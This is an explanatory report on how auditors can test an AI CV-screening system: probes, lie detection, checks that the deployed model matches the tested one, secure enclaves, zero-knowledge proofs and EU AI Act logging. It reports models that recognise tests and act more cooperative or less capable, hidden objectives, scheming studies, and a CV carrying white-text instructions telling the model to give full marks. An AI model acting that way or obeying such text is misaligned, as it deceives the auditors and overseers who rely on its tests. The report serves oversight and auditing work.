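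Explanations can mislead too. Casper and colleagues report that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. Suppose the system writes "limited warehouse experience" next to a candidate's score. The auditor can check this reason by adding two years of warehouse work to the CV. If the score hardly moves, the stated reason was probably wrong. If the score rises, experience does matter, but the explanation may still have left out something that affected the score more, such as a career break.

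Access to a model's internals allows a different kind of test. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may be telling users what suits their politics. If a second program cannot work out from the chatbot's internal numbers whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of harmless-looking conversations. An auditor could similarly test whether a program can work out applicants' sex from the internal numbers of a screening model. If it can, the result would be hard to interpret, because a model may hold information that it never uses, and career breaks alone would give the program a clue to an applicant's sex. It would be more useful to find that the program fails, although a better one might still succeed.

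An auditor who has the parameters can also retrain a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that retraining on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. The screening system could have a similar weakness if the supplier had trained it to stop penalising older applicants and then adapted it for each new customer. Retraining a copy on one customer's past hires would show whether the penalty comes back.

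Google took the opposite view in 2021 while lobbying the EU on the draft AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave testing of inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but their paper surveys methods and does not measure how much each kind of access improves an audit.

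### Measuring the value of access

Goyal and colleagues measured this for three audit tasks in November 2026. For each task, they trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied a probe's level of access to the audited model, how many queries it had, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing capacity. At the lowest level, a probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the score or probabilities behind the answer. Higher levels added hidden layers, the sets of intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, starting with the layer nearest the output.

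For the fairness task, the researchers measured the average error. For example, if the true gap between two groups is 6 percentage points in one model and 10 in another, and a probe estimates 9 and 8, its errors are 3 and 2 points, for an average of 2.5.

In the other two tasks, the probe had to tell dishonest answers from honest ones. Its score was the AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

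A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when lies are rare. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 90 per cent of lies while flagging 5 per cent of honest replies. If only 10 of 10,000 replies are lies, it will flag 9 of them along with about 500 honest replies.

### Estimating a fairness gap

The fairness task used the 1,650 small classifiers mentioned earlier. For all but the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger probes cut it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the internals cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate those averages.

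The finding about computing capacity may not carry over to real audits. An auditor would subtract one group's average from the other's, which takes very little computation, whereas the probes had to learn the task from examples. The smallest probes were also at a severe disadvantage with 50 or 100 queries, because the size limit left only one or two units in each of their layers.

### Detecting substituted answers

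In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different input. Probes that saw only yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries, because a prediction alone doesn't show which input produced it.

Access to the score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers lose. With all these gains, the average AUROC was still only about 0.69. That average includes probes trained on a single query per model, which performed close to chance. Performance improved with more queries, up to about 100.

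The researchers had designed the substitutions to be hard to spot. When they tried a cruder version, they could detect it almost perfectly from the score alone. Careless cheating is therefore much easier to catch when a supplier shows its scores as well as its decisions.

The experiment assumes that the developer shows the real hidden layers for whichever input it used. A developer willing to falsify answers might falsify the hidden layers too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a single output, but an auditor would need a capable probe and many samples to detect the falsification.

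### Detecting lies

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had judged whether simple statements were true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city, under instructions either to tell the truth or to deceive. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instruction. This table shows the largest probes' average AUROC across the four models.

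| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored slightly higher (0.92) than 3,000 transcripts without one (0.90), but the models differed a lot. For Qwen, the hidden layer helped far more than the extra transcripts (0.98 against 0.88). For Gemma, the two were equal at 0.93, and for Mistral, the extra transcripts did better (0.88 against 0.85). An auditor who has measured this trade-off on one model cannot assume it holds for another.

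With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger improved the AUROC by at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, did about as well as the best probes in almost every case. Running all the transcripts through the four models took a total of 2.4 hours of graphics-processor time. An auditor with access to the internals can therefore run this kind of test with little computing power.

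The detectors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With full access and all the training data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, models denied knowing an answer after the user stated a harmful purpose. In another, they described their character as the opposite of what they normally said. The detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance (0.49 and 0.47) when the models lied by choosing a different multiple-choice option from their usual one.

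Probes with access to hidden layers performed slightly worse on new lies, on average, when they were trained on more data. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise a model that had been told to lie, which is little help when a model lies for another reason. A supplier that advertises a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.99 should therefore have to say which lies the detector was tested on.

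### Limits of the experiments

The classifiers in both tasks were equally small and were trained on synthetic data. The language models were realistic in size, but the lies came from a benchmark.

Every result is also a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because a better method might do more. The probes failed to detect substituted answers from predictions alone, but this does not prove that detection is impossible. An auditor who can get the model's real answers another way, such as through a customer's account, can compare them with the answers given in the audit.

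The experiments also used probes to read hidden layers but left out the methods that matter most to Casper and colleagues' argument: searching with gradients, retraining the model, inspecting its training data and choosing each query based on earlier answers. The fairness result is therefore little evidence of whether access to internals helps auditors find a rare failure.

### The search for a hidden objective

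In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues came closer to testing that argument with an auditing game, in which teams looked for a language model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's parameters and training data uncovered the objective, and the team that could only query the model did not.

The organisers of such a game know what there is to find, so when a team finds nothing, they can tell whether it missed something. Nobody can tell this in a real audit. If the query-only team had been auditing a commercial product, it might have reported finding no hidden objective, and its client might have been reassured.

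The exercise does not show whether the parameters or the training data made the difference, since the successful team had both. One team's failure also does not prove that queries could never have worked. Other research found a smaller benefit from access to internals. Goyal and colleagues cite work by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim in which deception detectors that used a model's internals only weakly outperformed those that did not.

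### When users get something different

All tests of outputs assume that the auditor sees the behaviour users get, but the auditor may be shown better behaviour. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests in advance can improve the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The mismatch can also be accidental, for example if a supplier gives the auditor its newest version while most customers still use the old one.

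Some models also recognise when they are being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* says this sometimes lets them appear less capable or more cooperative than they are. Apollo Research (2026) argues that this recognition undermines the evidence from evaluations and becomes harder to detect as models become more capable. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that an Anthropic model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated as part of a test.

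A model's internals can show that it recognises a test even when it never says so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's figures for two of its recent models. Readings of the models' internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed behaviour. Without such an estimate, an auditor cannot correct the test results for this effect.

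A small model that only scores CVs is unlikely to distinguish a test from normal use. The product would be more likely to do so if the supplier rebuilt it on a large language model, and invented CVs would be the easiest to detect. The auditor should therefore use real applications where possible.

### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

The auditor submitted the 300 warehouse applications through a test account, which the supplier could easily tell apart from its customers' accounts. To check whether the supplier treated the test account differently, the auditor asks the company's recruiters to resubmit 100 of the applications through their ordinary accounts, a few each day among the real ones. The supplier does not know when this is happening. If it treated even one in ten ordinary applications differently, the 100 would almost certainly include at least one that it treated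 differently.

The contract should allow unannounced tests in general terms, so that the auditor can run them without breaching the contract. The recruiters also need to mark the copied applications in their own files, or they might invite someone who applied last year.

The logistics company's own records provide another check, because they contain the scores the system gave last year, before anyone had planned an audit. Suppose the auditor resubmits 200 of those applications and 150 get the same score as before. The other 50, which all include career breaks, now score about 5 points higher. The supplier may have fixed a fault for everyone, or it may have raised these scores only for the audit. To find out which, the auditor can ask for the version records and submit another unannounced batch a month after the audit ends. If the supplier keeps logs, they should show the same model version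 and processing steps for test and ordinary applications.

Comparing scores is simple if the system always gives the same application the same score. Language models usually vary their answers, so the auditor has to compare patterns across many answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of checking whether an online service runs the model it advertises. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that could tell different models apart by their writing about 98 per cent of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same family about 80 per cent of the time. When Cai and colleagues used such classifiers to distinguish models from compressed copies of the same models, the accuracy was about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

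Asking the models to identify themselves worked no better. They usually named their family and developer but gave reliable technical details less than 5 per cent of the time. Word probabilities are stronger evidence than text alone, but four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025 did not provide them.

An auditor can also compare the service with a copy of the promised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that uses prompts resembling ordinary customer traffic, so that the provider cannot single them out. In a simple version of a rank test, the auditor draws 99 answers to each prompt from the copy, gives these and the service's answer numerical scores, and notes where the service's answer ranks. If the service runs the same model in the same way, every rank is equally likely, so its answer should rank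 in the top tenth for about 10 of 100 prompts. If it does so for 30, the service is running a different model or running the same one differently.

Outputs may differ for legitimate reasons, because honest providers run the same model with different settings and equipment. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore compares a service with a range of legitimate configurations. The method met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest services in the test, and it detected a 10 per cent rate of substitution with a few hundred requests. Each audit cost a few cents in fees and took a few minutes of graphics-processor time.

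These methods require a copy of the genuine model, which the screening auditor does not have. If the product runs an unmodified open-weight model, the auditor can download a copy. Otherwise, the auditor can compare the test account with several customers' accounts, or use cryptographic methods to tie test results to one exact model file without disclosing the file.

If a deployed model behaves differently when an input looks like a test, an auditor can test the right model and still get unrepresentative answers. Comparing the tested model with the deployed one will not reveal this problem. Unannounced queries based on real applications reduce the risk because they look less like tests.

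### When to ask for internals

To estimate the error rate among warehouse applicants and the gap between men and women, the auditor should ask for more data. More test applications, more recruiter judgements and better demographic records would all narrow the uncertainty, whereas the system's parameters would add little. This holds whether or not small classifiers resemble real products, because both figures are averages of the system's outputs.

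Access to a model's internals is worth demanding when the auditor has reason to suspect something that ordinary inputs are unlikely to reveal, such as a hidden trigger, a suppressed ability or recognition of tests that the model doesn't mention. It is also worth demanding when every answer reaches the auditor through the supplier and the auditor can't check it independently. The logistics company has its own account, so its auditor can check the answers without access to the internals.

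To find the cause of the 16 per cent error rate, the auditor should first ask the supplier which program reads the CVs, which fixed rules adjust the scores and whose past decisions the model learned from. If most of those decisions concerned office jobs, the auditor has a likely explanation to test with a few hundred queries. If such tests fail to explain the errors, it makes sense to request access to the system's internals.

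That request can be quite narrow. The auditor could ask the supplier to run the 300 applications and return the numbers from one hidden layer, and could explain in advance what the test will look for. In the lie detection task, a single hidden layer provided most of the benefit, though the best layer depends on the task. Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify access, data and computing capacity together for each purpose. The auditor should also keep back some cases of a different kind from those used to develop the test, because a detector developed using only one kind of fault may miss others.

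## Inspecting a model without disclosing it

An auditor needs to compute with a model's parameters but doesn't need a copy of them. The supplier of the screening system, for example, could return the outputs of one hidden layer and keep the model itself. Several arrangements allow this, from inspection in a locked room to cryptographic proofs. They differ in how well they protect the supplier's secrets and how much the auditor has to trust the supplier.

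### A locked room

The simplest arrangement is for the auditor to visit the supplier's offices, where the supplier has put the model on a computer with no internet connection. The auditor brings the 300 warehouse applications and some analysis programs on a drive and works under supervision for a few days. The model's parameters stay on the computer, and the auditor leaves with the results once the supplier has checked them for secrets.

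During an on-site visit, an auditor can use any white-box method, such as gradient-based search or retraining a copy of the model, and can investigate unexpected results the same day. Casper and colleagues expect visits to be more flexible and efficient than remote access. They cite nuclear inspection as a precedent, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They also argue that a developer's own staff may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other. But they are unsure whether, without legal support, a company could enforce its security rules as firmly on visiting auditors as on employees.

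A locked room protects a model's parameters, which nobody can memorise, better than it protects facts an auditor could easily remember, such as which three recruitment agencies supplied the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a stricter agreement, or having an AI tool summarise what the company cannot share at all. But the rest of the team can't check what their colleagues saw, and a summary may leave out something important. To test the summaries, the auditor could ask to read a few of the original documents, chosen at random.

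The main burden of a visit is time. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and a small supplier might need to host two auditors for three days. The auditor has to prepare good questions beforehand, because a second visit depends on the supplier's goodwill or the contract. The supplier also sees every test the auditor runs.

The main weakness is that the model in the room may not be the one customers use. Comparing cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes, can help reveal this. A fingerprint is a short number that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single parameter gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. If the fingerprints match, the model in the room and the model on the live server are the same file. But the supplier's staff operate the live server, so a dishonest supplier could make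 it display any fingerprint.

### A restricted interface

The auditor can also work remotely, sending requests to the supplier's servers. The supplier returns selected internal numbers from the model, or runs the auditor's analysis program and returns the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its parameters. When they wrote, in early 2024, OpenAI already offered a limited version by letting customers retrain GPT-3.5 without receiving a copy.

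Auditors can't easily write a program for a model they can't see. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which the supplier provides a mock model with the same structure as the real one but nothing valuable in it. The auditor writes and debugs the program on the mock model, and then the supplier runs it on the real one.

If the screening model's hidden layer produces 500 numbers per application, the supplier returns 150,000 numbers for the 300 applications. The auditor can then check whether a simple program can use those numbers to pick out the applicants with foreign qualifications, and whether the applicants it picks out are the ones who score low.

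The supplier has to be careful about which numbers it returns, because an auditor can use some of them to calculate the model's parameters. Inside the model, each parameter multiplies an incoming number. If the interface reports an incoming number of 2 and a product of 1.5, the parameter must be 0.75. The numbers in two neighbouring layers can reveal just as much. Suppose each layer has 500 numbers, and each number in the second layer depends on 500 parameters and a constant. If an auditor sees both layers' numbers for 501 sufficiently varied applications and can undo the fixed function between the layers, they have enough equations to solve for all the parameters and constants.

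Casper and colleagues consider a ban on sharing parameters neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a model confidential. Sharing a small subset of them is unlikely to be a serious risk, while some other quantities could let the auditor reconstruct the rest. They suggest a procedure in which a developer can object to a specific request and someone rules on the objection. They also say that designing interfaces that are comprehensive, flexible and secure at the same time is an open research problem.

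Results from an interface are only as reliable as the supplier, which could run a different model or edit the numbers. Disclosing a small part of the model would make this harder. If the score is a weighted sum of the 500 numbers in the last hidden layer, the supplier can reveal just the 500 weights. The auditor multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products, and compares the results with the scores from the logistics company's ordinary account. A mismatch would show that something is wrong, but a match is weaker evidence because many different sets of 500 numbers produce the same score.

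The most useful internal material from a language model may be its reasoning trace, the ordinary text that many models write before they answer. Developers often show users only a summary of it. In 2025, Apollo Research worked with traces from OpenAI's models in a joint study of whether training can stop models from scheming, or pursuing hidden aims. Some traces contained remarks that the situation might be a test, which an auditor who saw only the answers would have missed. A trace is still incomplete evidence, because it can be as unreliable as a model's other explanations.

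Developers guard these traces partly because a competitor could train a model on them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists time limits and rate limits among the ways to manage an auditor's access to sensitive information. These limits also restrict what the auditor can conclude. At 1,000 traces a day for 30 days, an auditor can read at most 30,000. If none of them shows a hidden aim, the 3/n rule puts the true rate below about 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, provided the traces are independent and a hidden aim would be visible in them. Once access ends, the auditor can't repeat the test on later versions of the model.

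### How a secure enclave works

An auditor who visits the supplier or tests the model through an interface relies on a computer the supplier controls, and the supplier can see the tests. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, addresses both problems. Phones have long used enclaves to guard fingerprint and face data, and cloud companies now rent out servers with much larger ones.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the chip provides this protection. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a technician at the cloud company who copied the memory would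 get only scrambled data.

The auditor also needs to check what the enclave is doing, which encryption doesn't reveal. To allow this, the chip produces an attestation, a signed list of fingerprints of the software it has loaded. The auditor first sends the chip a fresh random number, which must appear in the attestation so that nobody can pass off an old one as new. Before sending anything else, the auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. The auditor must also know which software each fingerprint belongs to. Ideally the source code is public and anyone who compiles it gets an identical file with the same fingerprint.

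For the screening system, an audit in an enclave could go like this:

1. The supplier publishes the fingerprint of its model, which commits it to that exact file.
2. Both sides agree on a test program. It scores the 300 applications, counts those below 40 and outputs only the count.
3. One side rents the enclave and starts it, and both check the attestation.
4. The supplier sends the model and the auditor sends the applications, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
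5. The program checks the model against the published fingerprint and runs the test.
6. The enclave releases a signed statement with the fingerprints of the model, the program and the applications, and the result, 48 out of 300. It then shuts down and erases its memory.

The enclave hides the applications from the supplier and the model from the auditor. The only extra thing its renter can do is switch it off.

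Both sides must be able to inspect the agreed program, but the supplier's code for running the model may be secret, and so may the auditor's analysis. Trask, Messing and colleagues' solution uses the fact that secret code is made up of elementary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, which are not secret. The code's owner can hide parts of it if the enclave confirms that those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

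### Enclave trials

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried the approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The enclave combined an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor on Microsoft's cloud. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's tests, so nothing in the enclave was really secret. The researcher could also see the model's full structure.

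The trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but it provided little evidence about whether the procedure would protect a commercial model.

Google DeepMind ran a more realistic pilot, which it announced in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, with prompts from a reserve set that no model had processed. The prompts came from MLCommons, a consortium that produces benchmarks, and covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation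 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators couldn't see the model's parameters and that Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

The hardware was a single H100 with an Intel processor on Google's cloud. Larger models need many processors, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between them could leak information about the model.

The pilot also fell short of its design in ways that matter to an auditor. Google's code for running the model relied on proprietary components that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI accepted that not all the code could be inspected or checked against the approved list. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact build of the operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

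An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not colluding. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to verify the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests, though probably less than if it had sent Google the prompts. An auditor who wanted stronger evidence could insist on a cloud company with no stake in the result. Trask, Messing and colleagues' paper does not give the model's test scores, so it provides evidence about the procedure but not about Gemini's safety.

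### What enclaves cost and where they fail

The paper on the Gemini pilot reports a computing overhead below 5 per cent, but that figure comes from NVIDIA. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead of their own system. They ran Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave with no graphics processor, and compressed it to 4 bits per parameter to fit it into memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

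| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| No enclave, graphics processor | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 per cent, but it more than doubled the cost because the researchers had to rent a larger machine. Running the model without a graphics processor raised the cost much more. The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of using a graphics processor, is for the set-up without an enclave. With the enclave, the paper's prices imply a factor of about 48. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with suitable graphics processors to cost perhaps 5 times as much as ordinary use.

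Even the slow version would be cheap for a small audit. If a screening system built on such a model wrote 500 tokens about each of 300 applicants, the test would cost about $9 and take 23 hours. Compression is the more serious drawback, because the auditor tests a slightly different model. The compressed model in the enclave got 51.4 per cent right on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full model on a graphics processor, though other settings also differed. Schnabl and colleagues' system can attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, but it cannot attest that the two treat applicants alike.

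Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves, for example by inferring secrets from the timing of a chip's operations or by tampering with how it addresses memory. Manufacturers issue fixes, and an auditor can refuse an attestation from a chip that lacks them. Running the same audit on several makes of enclave would also help, because an attacker would have to break all of them to forge the result. But this would make the supplier's secrets less safe, since breaking any one enclave would expose the model.

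### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the supplier runs the model on its own computers and proves mathematically that it did so correctly, without revealing the parameters. The auditor doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

The supplier first publishes a commitment to the model's parameters. This is similar to a fingerprint but includes random numbers, so nobody can use it to confirm a guess. An ordinary fingerprint would not hide a secret cut-off score between 0 and 100, because anyone could calculate the fingerprints of all 101 whole numbers and see which one matched.

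The supplier then runs the model on an application and records every intermediate number. It has to prove that each number follows from the earlier ones without showing the record, which would reveal the model. To do this, it turns the record into a polynomial, a formula like 3x² + 2x + 1 but with perhaps a million terms. A single false number produces a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of that size can agree at no more than about a million points. Once the supplier has committed to its polynomial, the auditor picks one point at random from a billion billion and checks the value there. A false record would pass at most about once in a trillion attempts. The supplier adds random terms so that the value reveals nothing about the parameters. Real systems are more elaborate, but many use this idea.

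Anyone who has the commitment, the application, the score and the proof can verify the result. To prove an error rate, the supplier proves all 300 scores and then proves that 48 of them are below 40. It doesn't have to reveal the individual scores.

In *NanoZK* (2026), the supplier publishes a fingerprint of each layer's output and proves each layer separately, which lets many computers work at once. The proofs take up about 7 kilobytes per layer, and the verifier accepts the result only if all of them pass.

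Producing the proofs is slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives times for three sizes of GPT-2, measured with 32 processor threads and inputs of only 16 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports times for an existing system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The largest models are in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving how a developer trained a model.

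| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 104 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Smallest of four families | 125 million | 16 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
| Largest of four families | 13 billion | 131 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |

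These times are not directly comparable, because the systems and input lengths differ. The *zkLLMPoT* times are for 512 tokens and cover only selected operations, so a complete proof would take longer. In that paper, a model 104 times larger took only 8.3 times as long. Verification is much faster than proving. For Llama 2, it took 2.4 seconds, and the proof was 183 kilobytes.

At the Llama 2 speed, proving 300 scores would take about 32 hours, which is tolerable for a yearly audit. Proving the scores of all 1,000 people who apply to the logistics company each year would take about four and a half days. This would be too slow for a service that answers millions of people. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. Scores from a purpose-built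 screening model with a few million parameters should be far quicker to prove than scores from any model in the table.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a faster protocol that gives up some secrecy. The supplier commits to all the intermediate numbers in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along one path through the network, which the auditor can check in about 12 milliseconds. But the 3.4-megabyte proof includes the parameters on that path, so each further check may disclose a little more of the model.

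Another drawback of zero-knowledge proofs for auditors is that the supplier sees the test applications, because it has to run the model on them. The supplier must therefore commit to its model before it receives them, or it could adjust the model to pass. The auditor also needs new test applications the next year, because the supplier will already know the old ones.

### What a valid proof leaves open

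*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the announcement of the Gemini pilot, says the method removes the need to choose between exposing the tests and exposing the model. That is nearly right for a fixed set of secret prompts and a model that fits in an enclave, but an audit has to establish more than a score on fixed prompts.

A cryptographic proof can confirm a test result but not that the test was sound. The supplier could prove its 4.6 per cent error rate this way, but the proof would not reveal the unreadable files or the shortage of warehouse applications that the auditor found in the test records. Bicakci makes the same point about scoring grant proposals, where attestation can prove that an agency applied its declared criteria even if the criteria are flawed or the model learned a bias from its training data.

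Data can also be false before anyone takes its fingerprint. A matching fingerprint shows only that the 300 applications haven't changed since then. Confirming that real people wrote them, and that the recruiters judged them without seeing the scores, still takes record checks and interviews.

The tested model must also be the one that scores real applicants. Schnabl and colleagues extend their protocol to cover this by running the live service in an enclave too. The enclave will not start if the model's fingerprint differs from the audited model's, and each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audit result. Anthropic has researched a related technique in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read customers' data. It is meant to protect that data and the model's parameters, but an auditor could use the same kind of verification to check which software is running.

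Bicakci's design adds a record for each applicant. It contains the output, the time, and fingerprints of the file the applicant sent, the cleaned-up text the model received, the model and the scoring criteria. A rejected applicant could ask an independent body to check that the declared version of the model scored the CV they sent. The cleaning step removes hidden instructions, such as white text telling the model to give full marks, and the record lists what was removed. Bicakci recommends that someone independent keep the list of approved fingerprints, because an organisation that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest.

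For the screening system, this would require the supplier to rebuild its live service. Unannounced resubmissions through the recruiters' accounts provide weaker evidence but are much cheaper.

Technical opacity remains as well. An enclave can run a gradient search or train a probe on hidden layers, but interpreting the results is as hard as it would be with a copy of the model. The work is also less flexible than in a locked room, where an auditor who notices something odd can look further at once. In an enclave, the auditor first has to write another program and have the supplier approve it.

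That approval brings back much of the original conflict. An analysis program could return the parameters one by one, and the attestation would still confirm that the enclave had run it. Someone at the supplier therefore has to read each program and decide whether its output gives away too much. If they refuse, the two sides end up arguing about code instead of files. Trask, Messing and colleagues report that the main obstacle is now legal agreements and code review rather than computing. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' assets and expects the results to inform voluntary standards, which might shorten such disputes.

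*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 the paper described the top two levels as not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

The screening auditor doesn't need most of these techniques, because they can already get the scores through the logistics company's account. The auditor should ask the supplier to give an independent party a fingerprint of every version it releases. This costs almost nothing and would later help to show which version scored which applicants. If queries and a description of the training data don't explain the errors, two or three days inspecting the model in a locked room would probably be more useful than a cryptographic proof. An enclave would make more sense for an auditor who wanted to test several suppliers every year with the same secret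 set of applications.

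## Monitoring after release and the powers of authorities

Once the logistics company starts using the screening system, the company, rather than the supplier, gathers new evidence about it. The company has the applications and the scores, and it knows which applicants its recruiters invited against the system's advice, who complained, whom it hired and how those hires performed. A supplier that refuses to show its model can't withhold these records because it never had them, although a badly drafted contract may still stop the company from sharing the scores.

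A low number of overrides is weak evidence that recruiters agreed with the system unless the records also show how many applications they opened. Suppose 600 of last year's 1,000 applicants scored below 40 and recruiters invited 9 of them anyway. If the recruiters opened only 20 of those 600 applications, they disagreed with the system in almost half the cases they looked at, and nobody considered the other 580. The 20 are not typical, because a recruiter probably had some reason to open them.

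Complaints are even less representative. An applicant who gets a standard rejection letter can't know that they were denied an interview because of a career break. Complaints can therefore help an auditor find faults, but not measure how common they are.

### What the logs contain

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, such as live facial recognition. Those systems' logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs led to a match, and who verified the result.

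That list leaves out the faces that did not match. The police in the *Bridges* case could not calculate error rates because their system deleted those faces, and a system that logged only the legal minimum would leave an auditor with the same problem.

Providers of recruitment systems choose what to log, within the general aims of Article 12. Logging a few particular fields greatly helps an auditor.

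| Field in the log | What it lets the auditor do | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The file the applicant sent | Submit the same CV again | A changed score could come from the file or the system |
| The text the system extracted | Check that it read the CV correctly | A misread CV looks like a weak applicant |
| Model version and cut-off | Link the decision to a tested version | Updates leave no trace |
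| Errors and blank results | Count the CVs that the system could not read | Those applicants disappear from the statistics |
| Who opened the application, and when | Tell agreement from not looking | Every rejection looks like a human decision |

The Act does not expressly require logs to include a version number. But the auditor has a good argument for including one, because a log can hardly help anyone notice a substantial modification if it doesn't show when the model changed.

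Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is short for an audit because an auditor who comes once a year may find only half the year's logs, and the record of a January rejection may be deleted before the applicant complains in August. On the first day of the audit, the auditor should therefore ask the client to suspend deletion. The client can reduce the privacy risk by removing names and contact details from the copies it keeps for the audit.

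If the system runs on the supplier's servers, the logs may also be split, with the supplier holding the extracted text and version number and the company holding only the score. Article 21 requires the supplier to give its logs to an authority that makes a reasoned request, but not to a customer's auditor. The instructions for use must describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, so the auditor should read those instructions before accepting that a record doesn't exist.

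### Who has to monitor

Under Article 26, the logistics company must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. This gives the provider some influence over what the company looks for. If the instructions don't mention career breaks, a company that follows them exactly may never check whether career breaks have an effect.

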